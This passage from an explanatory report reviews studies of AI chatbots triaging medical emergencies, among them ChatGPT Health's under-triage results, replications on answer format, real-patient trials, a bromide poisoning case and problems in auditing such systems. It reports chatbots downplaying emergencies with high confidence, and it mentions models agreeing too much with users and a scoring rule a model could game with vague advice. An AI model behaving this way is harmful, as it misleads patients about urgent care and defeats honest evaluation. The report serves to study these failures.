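|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |
| All six | 18 of 96 | 15 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17%) |

The headline miss rate of 52% (33 of 64) comes from the first two rows. Pooling all six conditions gives 17%, which is no closer to a true rate, because the team picked the extra four for being classic cases. Adding four more like them would have lowered the figure to about 10%. As with test calls, the overall rate depends on which cases the testers include. It is more informative to say that ChatGPT Health nearly always missed one emergency, sometimes missed another and never missed the other four.

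All 33 wrong answers were C. In the asthma answers, ChatGPT Health often mentioned a warning sign and then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Weilnhammer and colleagues saw something similar in their psychiatric cases. Chatbots noted that a patient was getting much worse but did not treat this as an emergency because a familiar sign, such as active suicidal intent, was missing. Stated confidence would not have warned the user in either test. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the psychiatric chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of their missed emergencies.

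The rate also depends on how strict the answer key is. The key accepts either C or D for 12 other scenarios, including appendicitis and a bleeding stomach or gut. ChatGPT Health chose C in 279 of those 384 answers and something even less urgent in two. If the key had demanded the emergency department for all 12, the under-triage rate across every emergency would have been

(33 + 279 + 2) / (192 + 384) = 314/576 ≈ 55%.

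If the key had instead kept those 12 as they were and also accepted C for asthma, the only misses would have been the five for ketoacidosis, or 3% of the 160 answers. Few doctors would insist on the emergency department for all 12 scenarios, since they include a suspected clot in the leg. But appendicitis is not obviously a milder emergency than this asthma attack.

### Why 64 answers are not 64 cases

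Ramaswamy and colleagues used 16 versions of each vignette, keeping the illness and symptoms the same and varying other details to see whether the advice changed. It mostly didn't, so the extra versions add little information about how ChatGPT Health handles emergencies in general.

The earlier formula for clustered test calls gives a rough idea of how little. With 13, 15, 5 and 0 wrong answers out of 16, the correlation between two answers to the same vignette is about 0.62, so the 64 answers are worth about

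64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62) ≈ 6

independent ones. If they were 64 independent cases, the margin of error around 52% would be about 12 percentage points either way. With six it is about 39 points. Counting the two versions of each illness as one case would leave the equivalent of about three independent answers. The correlation is itself a rough estimate, because it comes from only four vignettes. The same 64 answers spread over 64 different emergencies would have given the 12-point margin.

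According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's three reviewers was concerned that a major claim rested on only four emergency vignettes. The team replied that the small number limited precision but that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. It then ran the four textbook emergencies. In the second round, the reviewer pointed out that the original emergencies covered just two conditions, that asthma dominated, and that the model seemed to do better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer added that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its output.

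The published article gives the number of vignettes, names the two conditions and says that nobody has tested whether the failure extends to other acute illnesses. Accounts for the public left out much of this. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the hospital's announcement, mentions the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions and says the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care, but doesn't say that there were four such vignettes. Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade news site, reported that the chatbot had not sent patients with ketoacidosis to hospital, although it had done so in 27 of 32 answers.

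### Six newer models and four formats

An Australian team, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), tested how much the instruction to pick one letter without asking anything mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic version of each vignette, with a white patient, no comment from a friend and no obstacle to care. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region.

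The replication used four formats. The first was the original prompt, word for word. The second kept the description of the case but removed the instructions about how to answer. For the other two, the team asked a language model to rewrite each case as a patient might put it, without adding or dropping facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The models answered the rewritten messages in free text in one format and with a single letter in the other.

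| Description of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but under-triage on the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50%. With the original prompt, all eight misses were on the asthma vignette without findings. For the asthma vignette with findings, the models recommended the emergency department in all 12 answers, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in three of 16.

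The newer models got this vignette right in the same forced-choice format, so the format can't explain why ChatGPT Health got it wrong. The model behind ChatGPT Health is a more likely explanation. GPT-5-mini also leaned towards under-triage in AcuityBench.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that their 17% should be compared with 25%, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four basic versions. This compares like with like, but it is generous to ChatGPT Health, which was right about the asthma patient without findings only once in 16 tries, on the basic version. A better estimate of how often it under-triages these four vignettes is 33 of 64 (52%).

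### "Be seen today"

The models' free-text advice was more careful than the 50% result makes it look. For the ketoacidosis patient without blood results, they typically wrote that this could be ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. For the asthma patient without findings, they recommended being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

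None of the four letters means "today", although much of the advice fell between C ("within 24–48 hours") and D ("go to the emergency department now"). Two language models acted as judges and converted each free-text answer to a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if X" became a C. Every answer to an emergency case that the judges marked as under-triage got a C rather than an A or a B.

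Of the 720 free-text answers to the rewritten messages, 60% were conditional, meaning they made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. On the four emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted these by searching for keywords, so the percentages are approximate.

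Whether such an answer is a miss depends on what the patient does next. In one of the conditional answers, the threshold for going to hospital was a glucose above 250. The patient's glucose is 320 in the version of the ketoacidosis vignette that includes findings, so he would have gone to hospital if he had tested himself and followed that advice. But he needs a meter, has to read it correctly and must then act on the result, whereas "go now" requires him only to act. The Oxford results suggest that some people would not complete all three steps.

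A better scoring rule would credit conditional advice when the condition is specific, the patient can check it, and it is true of the case. "Go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250" would then count as correct for this patient. "Seek help if you get worse" would not, because otherwise a model could score full marks by adding it to every answer.

People also disagree about how to turn free text into levels. When two psychiatrists coded free-text recommendations from the 15 psychiatric chatbots, they agreed with each other on about 83%, and with the language model used as a judge on about 82%. The model was about as good a judge as a second human, but the two psychiatrists still chose different levels for roughly one answer in six. Weilnhammer and colleagues also gave their coders a category for advice to seek medical assessment that didn't say when. A four-letter scale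 has no such category.

### The dispute over the asthma patient

Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. The emergency physician who co-authored and audited the replication did not accept that the emergency department was the only right answer for the asthma patient. The physician also judged that the two sampled answers about the asthma and ketoacidosis patients without findings were safe, and that C was the appropriate level for both.

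The two versions of the asthma vignette should be judged differently. In the version with a raised carbon dioxide level and low oxygen, the case for the emergency department is strong, and all six newer models recommended it. A patient with those results would usually have been in a hospital already for the blood test. The version without these findings describes a man who has been wheezing for 12 hours and whose inhaler has only partly helped. The newer models mostly chose C for him in every format, and the auditing physician also chose C. The Mount Sinai team removed the most alarming facts but kept the label D, just as it removed the strep test but kept the label A.

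Without the disputed vignette, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls to 18 of 48, or 38%. This is still poor, and most of the 18 under-triaged responses were for the asthma patient, whose blood results should have made the urgency clear.

### A claim the authors took back

The first version of the replication, from March 2026, had a bolder title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. It argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. The evidence came from 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models scored 70.1% on these scenarios with natural messages and 63.6% with the exam format.

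In an asthma case from this set, three of the five models each recommended emergency care in zero to six of 25 attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they answered in free text. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

On the original 60 vignettes, free text did slightly worse than the exam format. In the latest version, the authors therefore say the claim about natural conversation doesn't hold in general, and they use a more modest title. They suggest several reasons for the reversal. Their scenarios were different, and their patient with ketoacidosis was far more obviously ill, with three days of missed insulin, vomiting and fruity-smelling breath. The earlier comparison also changed several things at once, including the background instructions and sometimes the amount of information.

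Even the newer design can't fully separate differences in the model's advice from differences in scoring, because the model produced a new answer for each format. If the free-text answer is scored as a C and the letter is a D, the model may have given different advice, or the judges may have underrated the urgency of the same advice. The letters were recorded directly, while two judges scored the free text and disagreed on 11.5% of the answers. The original prompt also asked for an explanation, which the single-letter format forbade. One way to separate the two explanations would be to have the model write its advice first and then choose the letter that best matches it, so that both scores refer to the same advice.

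The replication shares the original test's weakness, since the 17%, 50% and 21% come from the same four vignettes, with two answers from each model. About three quarters of the increase from 17% to 50% comes from two of the vignettes, ketoacidosis without blood results and asthma with findings. The replication shows that format can change the result a great deal, but it does not show how large the effect would be across emergencies in general.

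### What forced choice does inside a model

A companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), looked for the effect inside three small open models and found that multiple choice lowered one model's score and raised another's. With the rewritten messages, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 55% when answering with a letter and 72% in free text, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 82% with a letter and 72% in free text. A third model, Qwen3-8B, also did slightly better with a letter, but the difference could be due to chance.

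For the smallest model, the layout of the options seems to have been the problem. In 14 cases it gave the right answer in free text but chose the wrong letter, each time picking B (a doctor within weeks) when the answer was C. When the researchers matched the letters to the options in all 23 other possible orders, its average accuracy rose to 70%, close to its free-text score. When the formats led to different advice, the advice usually differed by only one level.

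The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases using only the models' internal activity. It worked almost perfectly while the models were reading the case, whichever answer format they were about to use. Just before the answer began, it did much worse on Gemma 3 12B and no better than chance on Qwen. The researchers interpret this to mean that format matters more when a model selects its answer than in its understanding of the case. That is plausible, but the classifier's accuracy fell just as much before free-text answers, so the drop alone can't explain why the two formats gave different results. Altering some of the internal features linked to format in the smallest model changed at most two of its 60 answers.

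Changing the instructions can affect scores as much as changing the answer format. In the replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a long instruction to reason like a clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90%, compared with 74% on the same messages in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 81% to 67%. Each model answered each case only once with this instruction, so the exact size of each change is uncertain.

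### OpenAI's reply and the case for clean vignettes

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that OpenAI had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it while work on safety continued. Gizmodo reported the related argument that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk.

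The replication supports part of this reply, since the newer models often asked questions when the format allowed it. But a chatbot that could ask questions might still miss emergencies, and Bower's statement included no figures on how often ChatGPT Health missed them in real conversations. The case of the asthma patient with findings is also hard for OpenAI to explain, because the message already contained the decisive result and ChatGPT Health mentioned it before recommending a wait.

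Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that, if anything, ChatGPT Health would do worse with real patients than it did on their vignettes. The messages in the vignettes were complete and well organised, while real patients leave things out and misapply advice. If the system misses half of emergencies when it has complete, clear information, they write, it is unlikely to do better with incomplete information. In their reply to the reviewers, they called the error rates a likely lower bound.

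Their own data give this argument little support. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56% of the emergency answers when the message included findings and 47% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. For ketoacidosis, all five misses occurred when the message included blood results. The normal values apparently contributed, because ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the patient's good potassium and creatinine levels. The newer models also did no worse when a case was written in a patient's words, provided they answered with a letter. But those rewrites kept every fact, and a patient who forgets to mention having diabetes would be a much harder test. A clean vignette with a ban on questions makes one part of the task easier and removes another, so it can't show whether the under-triage rate in real use would be higher or lower.

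### Later tests

Newer models have missed fewer emergencies in other tests, but none of those tests repeats the original. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst. Each chatbot gave 50 answers to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in four of them (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight (16%) and Grok 4.1 in eleven (22%). Even if the 50 answers were independent, the margin of error around ChatGPT-5.5's 8% would run from about 3% to 19%. The scoring accepted some alternatives to the reference answer, which also makes the rates hard to compare with the 52%.

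*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) proposes judging triage tools on more than the urgency level they choose, including whether they ask enough questions and how clearly they communicate. Language models used as judges captured some of these qualities better than others, so the paper recommends using automated scoring to find broad problems across many cases and having clinicians review the results.

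Nobody has yet run the test that would answer OpenAI's main objection. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a conversation in which the model can ask questions and the patient's answers come from a script written in advance. This is the method of the Dutch test calls. The paired vignettes would suit it well: the patient with diabetes could open with his thirst and nausea, and give his glucose reading only when the model asked for it. Such a test would need far more than two illnesses. To estimate an under-triage rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about

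1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

different emergencies, even if each needs only one conversation.

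## Language models used by real patients

Researchers have begun to test language models on real patients, but mostly on people who were about to see a doctor anyway. These studies can show whether a model takes a good history or suggests the right diagnosis, but not how often someone having a heart attack would stay home on its advice, because a doctor was going to see the patient whatever the model advised.

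### 98 patients and no safety stops

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025 (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Patients typed their answers to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation over a screen-sharing video call and had to stop it if someone was in immediate danger, the chatbot seriously upset the patient, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop.

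One hundred patients finished a conversation, and the 98 who then saw a doctor entered the analysis. The supervisors stopped none of the conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper 95% bound on the rate of safety stops is

3 / 98 ≈ 3%.

The team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through because the computers were slow. The bound for either model alone is therefore about 6%.

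On three occasions a supervisor spoke up without stopping the conversation. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE about the date of an operation. In the first two cases, a doctor supplied a check for danger and safety-net advice, which are both central to triage. Three interventions in 100 conversations are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The supervisors also talked to every patient afterwards and could correct any mistakes AMIE had made.

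The study didn't test triage. Clinic staff had already judged that none of these patients needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to do so safely with real patients has not been studied. The sample of 98 patients was also too small to reveal much about serious harm. Dutch out-of-hours care has 6 serious adverse events per 100,000 contacts, and a service with 100 times that rate would still have a better than even chance of seeing 98 patients without a serious adverse event.

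The results on diagnosis are more informative. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients (90%) and put it first for 55 (56%). Symptom checkers put the right diagnosis first in 34% to 38% of written cases, though the illnesses in those cases differed from those of AMIE's patients. Three doctors set the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's list. But the clinic had sent that list to the patient's own doctor before the appointment, so it may have influenced what that doctor recorded. Tests confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 patients.

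Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's treatment and follow-up plans about as safe as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans, so nobody acted on them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

Language models are often closely supervised in studies with real patients. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan, whose replies a doctor must rate within 15 minutes, and Therabot, a mental health chatbot whose staff monitor every response. No doctor checks the replies when someone asks ChatGPT about chest pain. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a retrospective comparison of an intake system's recommendations with doctors' decisions in virtual urgent care, but that system used older machine learning and fixed rules instead of a language model.

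### Interviews before an appointment

Other studies have had less supervision and many more participants. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients or their carers at two hospitals in western China. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients on their phones just before they saw a specialist, and the specialist read its report. One group used PreA alone, one used it with help from a member of staff, and one didn't use it.

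Patients who used PreA without help from staff spent 3.1 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who didn't use it. Including the specialist's time reading the report reduces the time saved from 29% to about 24%. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the reports as far more useful than the usual ones, which gave only age and sex. Help from staff made no clear difference. The trial didn't follow the patients' health, so it can't show whether the shorter consultations led to more missed diagnoses.

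*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in Google's health app that used the same model. One followed a set procedure for preparing a patient for an appointment, and the other had minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 American adults and 866 conversations. Immediately after the conversation, 74% of those using the structured version felt prepared for their appointment, compared with 57% of the others.

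Clinicians then reviewed 272 completed conversations and scored each step from 1 to 5 for safety. At least one step scored below 4 in 12 of 189 structured conversations and 3 of 83 ordinary ones (counts calculated from the published percentages), a difference that could be due to chance. Together, these make up 5.5% of the conversations, whereas the AMIE supervisors stopped none of theirs. The chatbots were different, but so were the thresholds, since a doctor may mark down one sentence in a transcript without thinking it dangerous enough to stop a conversation.

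The clinicians' scores did not correlate significantly with what patients thought of the same conversations, so satisfaction was again a poor guide to quality. Two weeks later, Tan and colleagues received follow-up replies about only 95 conversations, and the person had seen a clinician in only 59 of those cases. Alphabet funded this study too.

The two trials also used different comparisons. Tao and colleagues compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Tan and colleagues compared two chatbots, so their trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better than preparing alone. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of such trials, warns that comparison groups are inconsistent and often much less engaging than the chatbot. Patients may then report feeling better prepared simply because the chatbot held their attention.

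### Nearly 14,000 Fitbit users

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, is the study closest to ordinary use. In the app for Fitbit activity trackers, 13,917 people described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot and saw a list of possible causes. They did not need to have an appointment. The researchers told them the chatbot was for research and did not provide medical care.

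Four versions had instructions to gather more information before diagnosing, and they averaged about 28% higher accuracy than a version that let the user lead. This is better evidence for asking questions than the user ratings Sayres and colleagues collected. Breda and colleagues argue that the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead, but the Australian replication of the ChatGPT Health test found that newer models do sometimes ask questions.

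Clinicians read the chatbot's conversations with 517 users and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The chatbot's lists of five were more likely than the clinicians' lists to include the diagnosis that the user reported receiving from a healthcare provider (odds ratio 2.56). But the clinicians had to rely on the chatbot's questions and couldn't ask their own.

For triage, a greater weakness is that accuracy was measured only for the 1,228 users, about one in eleven, who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. If the chatbot wrongly reassured someone who then stayed at home, that person would have had no diagnosis to report. The accuracy figures therefore leave out many of the people whom bad advice could have hurt most. Some users may also have known their diagnosis before they started typing, which would make the chatbot's task easier.

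### A tool for clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence of how language models affect patients' health comes from AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians rather than patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read their notes during a visit, but leaves every decision to them. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a problem that the clinician must look at before continuing.

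*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Some of the researchers worked for Penda and others for OpenAI. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%, which is a reason for caution when a company's model grades a tool built on another of its models.

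The published figures imply that the reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it reported not feeling better, a difference that could be chance. Most patients evidently recovered whether or not the clinician had made an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial, then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar, although the tool again improved diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial's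 investigators linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

The trial doesn't prove that the tool had no effect on health. If the groups were equal in size, the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer treatment failures to 0.8 points more, and the true range is wider because patients of the same clinician resemble each other. But the trial shows that clinicians' decisions can measurably improve without a measurable improvement in patients' health. Claims for patient-facing chatbots often rest on ratings of their answers, which are a less direct measure of health than the decisions that improved in Kenya.

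| Study | Who received the advice | Medical oversight | Comparison | Main outcomes | Funder or researchers' employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Patients, then their doctors | Doctor watched every conversation | None for safety; patients' own doctors for diagnosis | Safety stops, diagnosis | Alphabet |
| Tao and colleagues | Patients, then specialists | Specialist saw the patient afterwards | No chatbot | Length of consultation, ratings | Mostly universities and hospitals; also Tencent |
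| Tan and colleagues | Patients | Clinicians reviewed a sample later | Same model with minimal instructions | Patients' and clinicians' ratings | Alphabet |
| Breda and colleagues | Patients | Clinicians reviewed a sample later | Version that let the user lead; clinicians reading the conversations | Match with reported diagnosis | Google |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians | Clinician made every decision | Clinicians without the tool | Errors, recovery | Penda Health and OpenAI |
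| *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* | Clinicians | Clinician made every decision | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | University of Birmingham and others, with British public research support |

None of the four patient-facing studies compared a model's advice on urgency with what later happened to the patient. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. That trial may come closer to comparing advice with outcomes.

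### A man who replaced salt with bromide

The most detailed account of harm after chatbot advice is a report on a single patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he denied taking any medicines or supplements. His blood test appeared to show a very high chloride level. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the doctors held him involuntarily for psychiatric care.

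The chloride reading was false. Bromide, a chemically similar substance, can register as chloride on the usual laboratory test, and the man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Too much bromide causes bromism, which involves confusion and psychosis. Doctors often saw it in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives contained bromide. The man recovered over three weeks in hospital.

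Once he was better, he explained that he had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him and had decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He had read in the conversation that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

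The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, but they guessed from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a remark that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. A question about why he wanted a substitute might have prevented the poisoning.

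The case shows that the man had bromide poisoning and that his account of ChatGPT's part in it is plausible, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT told him. He might have tried the experiment anyway, since he had studied nutrition at college and had the idea of removing chloride before he asked. The doctors' own test doesn't reproduce his conversation, because they didn't know his wording or what he had typed earlier.

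One case also can't show how often such harm happens. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If the answers led to severe harm for one in a million of them, that would be 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year. Nearly all of those cases could go unpublished, because a case is published only if the patient mentions the chatbot and a doctor decides to write it up. This man's doctors might have recorded only a psychosis if he hadn't recovered enough to explain what had happened.

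### Who counts the harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports of harm involving AI, contains an abridged copy of the bromide report. Such a database can reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, but it can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs, because it doesn't record how many conversations ended well.

Lawsuits are another source of cases. In July 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covered a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another, over advice about a man's treatment for mental health problems. These are allegations, but a court can order a company to disclose a conversation, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do.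 Like Dutch disciplinary complaints, lawsuits cover only a small selection of cases.

Researchers haven't produced a rate either. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, published in August 2026 in *npj Digital Medicine*. The reviewers listed 22 kinds of harm but concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots have problems such as inventing facts and agreeing too much with the user, or how much these problems affect people.

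Medical device law offers a more systematic way to collect reports of harm. The United States, Britain and the European Union have long required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. Whether that duty covers a chatbot depends largely on whether the chatbot counts as a medical device, which depends on the purpose its maker intends. The SymptomAI paper states that its chatbot is a research prototype and not a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because the same program answers health questions and does many unrelated tasks.

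On 10 September, the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which makes recommendations for a future regulatory framework. These recommendations do not by themselves require developers to report anything.

Any reporting duty would also be harder for a chatbot developer to meet than for a telephone service. A Dutch out-of-hours service belongs to the same local health system as the patient's GP, who may learn of a missed heart attack and tell the service. A chatbot developer usually doesn't know that a user went to hospital, and the hospital doesn't know the patient used a chatbot unless the patient mentions it. Doctors could partly solve this by routinely asking patients what advice they had before coming in, and from whom.

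### What only a developer can measure

Only developers can count all the relevant conversations, which is necessary for calculating an error rate. They can use their logs to find how many people described chest pain, which version of the model replied, whether it asked a question, and what it advised. Doctors could review a random sample of those conversations and estimate how often the advice was not urgent enough, without knowing what happened to the users.

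Such a review would need plenty of real emergencies, but a large developer has them. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users are deciding whether to seek care, and 0.5% of those have an acute, life-threatening illness, the share that Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assumed for symptom checkers. That would be 15,000 emergencies a week. Estimating an under-triage rate near 5% to within one percentage point takes about

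1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,800

emergencies, or less than a day's worth. Finding them would be harder than counting them, because a search for "chest pain" would miss the person who types only that they feel tired and sick.

A developer could also randomly assign users to two versions of a model, for example one that must ask about danger signs before it answers and one that need not. Detecting a doubling of the Dutch rate of serious adverse events would take 780,000 contacts. On the same assumptions, the developer could enrol that many in about two days, far faster than any telephone service could.

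The logs alone don't show the full outcome, though. A user who writes "I'm in hospital now" reveals part of it, but one who never comes back may have recovered, lost interest or died. A follow-up question would help only a little, because users who have died can't reply and many others won't. Tan and colleagues got replies for 11% of their conversations, even though the users had volunteered for a study.

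Researchers would therefore have to link conversations to hospital and death records, as they have done for calls to NHS 111. Some American users have connected their medical records to ChatGPT, and a developer could start with those who give permission. These users probably differ from others, and may be ill more often or better organised. A fair count would need a wider group who agreed to the linkage before anyone knew how their illness would turn out. Independent researchers would also need to hold the records, so that the developer wasn't the only one checking its own advice.

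## Where language models differ from the services audited before

The case for using the older audit methods on language models is an argument from analogy. Those methods revealed something about the safety of telephone services and symptom checkers, and language models now do the same job, so the methods should reveal something about the safety of language models too.

The older audits had weaknesses. For example, a symptom checker's rank on textbook cases did not predict its rank on real people's posts. But the claim that language models do the same job as nurses and symptom checkers is open to more doubt, because a model differs from them in how often it changes, whether it may have seen the test cases, what people ask it, who can correct it, and what happens after the conversation.

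### Two models with one name

ChatGPT's free users had three generations of model in about five months. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) dates GPT-5.3 Instant to March and GPT-5.5 Instant to May. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant on 6 August (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

The August release left two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol in use, a new one in ordinary ChatGPT chats and the July one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On HealthBench Professional, a test made from clinicians' questions, the August model scored 54.0 out of 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 60.5 for the version in Codex. Some of the gap may come from settings, since 60.5 is the best score at any level of reasoning effort. Still, if a study reports only "GPT-5.6 Sol", readers can't tell which model gave the advice.

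Newer models also don't improve on everything. The August model beat GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional by 15.6 points but did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and planned to investigate why the results differed. In tests by the company Cortico, GPT-5.2 missed 2% of serious cases and gave overly urgent advice in 40% of benign ones. The six best newer models missed about as many serious cases (1.9% to 2.5%) but gave overly urgent advice in only 27% to 29% of benign ones. An audit of GPT-5.2 would therefore have given a good estimate of how often these newer models miss serious cases, but would have overestimated how often they raise false alarms.

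The same model can also answer the same message differently from one run to the next. In the forced-choice asthma runs by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in four of 25 attempts. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out, averages five runs on some scenarios. In one, Claude Opus averaged 1.2 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, so its five answers can't all have received the same whole-number mark.

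If a model gives dangerous advice in a share *p* of identical runs, the chance that *k* runs all look safe is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the chance *p* of an unsafe answer is 10% on each run, a single run will miss the problem nine times in ten, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A model's decisions can change more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated exactly. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each of several possible actions. Repeating a request word for word changed at most two of Jev's 135 decisions about whether it had enough information, while rewording the question changed 15 or 17, depending on the answer format.

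An audit of a language model goes out of date faster than an audit of a telephone service, because a model update can change the advice to millions of people in a day. Auditors therefore need to report the model's exact version, the date, the settings and the number of runs. Telephone services change too, gradually through staff turnover and sometimes through revisions, as when the Dutch foundation revised its chest pain questions in 2024. Nurses also differ from each other more visibly than two runs of one model do.

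### Cases the model may have seen

The 45 textbook cases used to test symptom checkers are online. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* also gives each case in a patient's words, with ChatGPT's answers and whether they were correct. A language model's training data may have included both the cases and the graded answers. Neither that possibility nor a high score on the cases shows whether a model learned from them.

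In software security, OpenAI was similarly concerned that known flaws had affected its models' scores, so it built a second test from flaws less than about three months old. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the old test and 39% on the new one. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but a drop that large is a good reason to distrust scores on old public test items.

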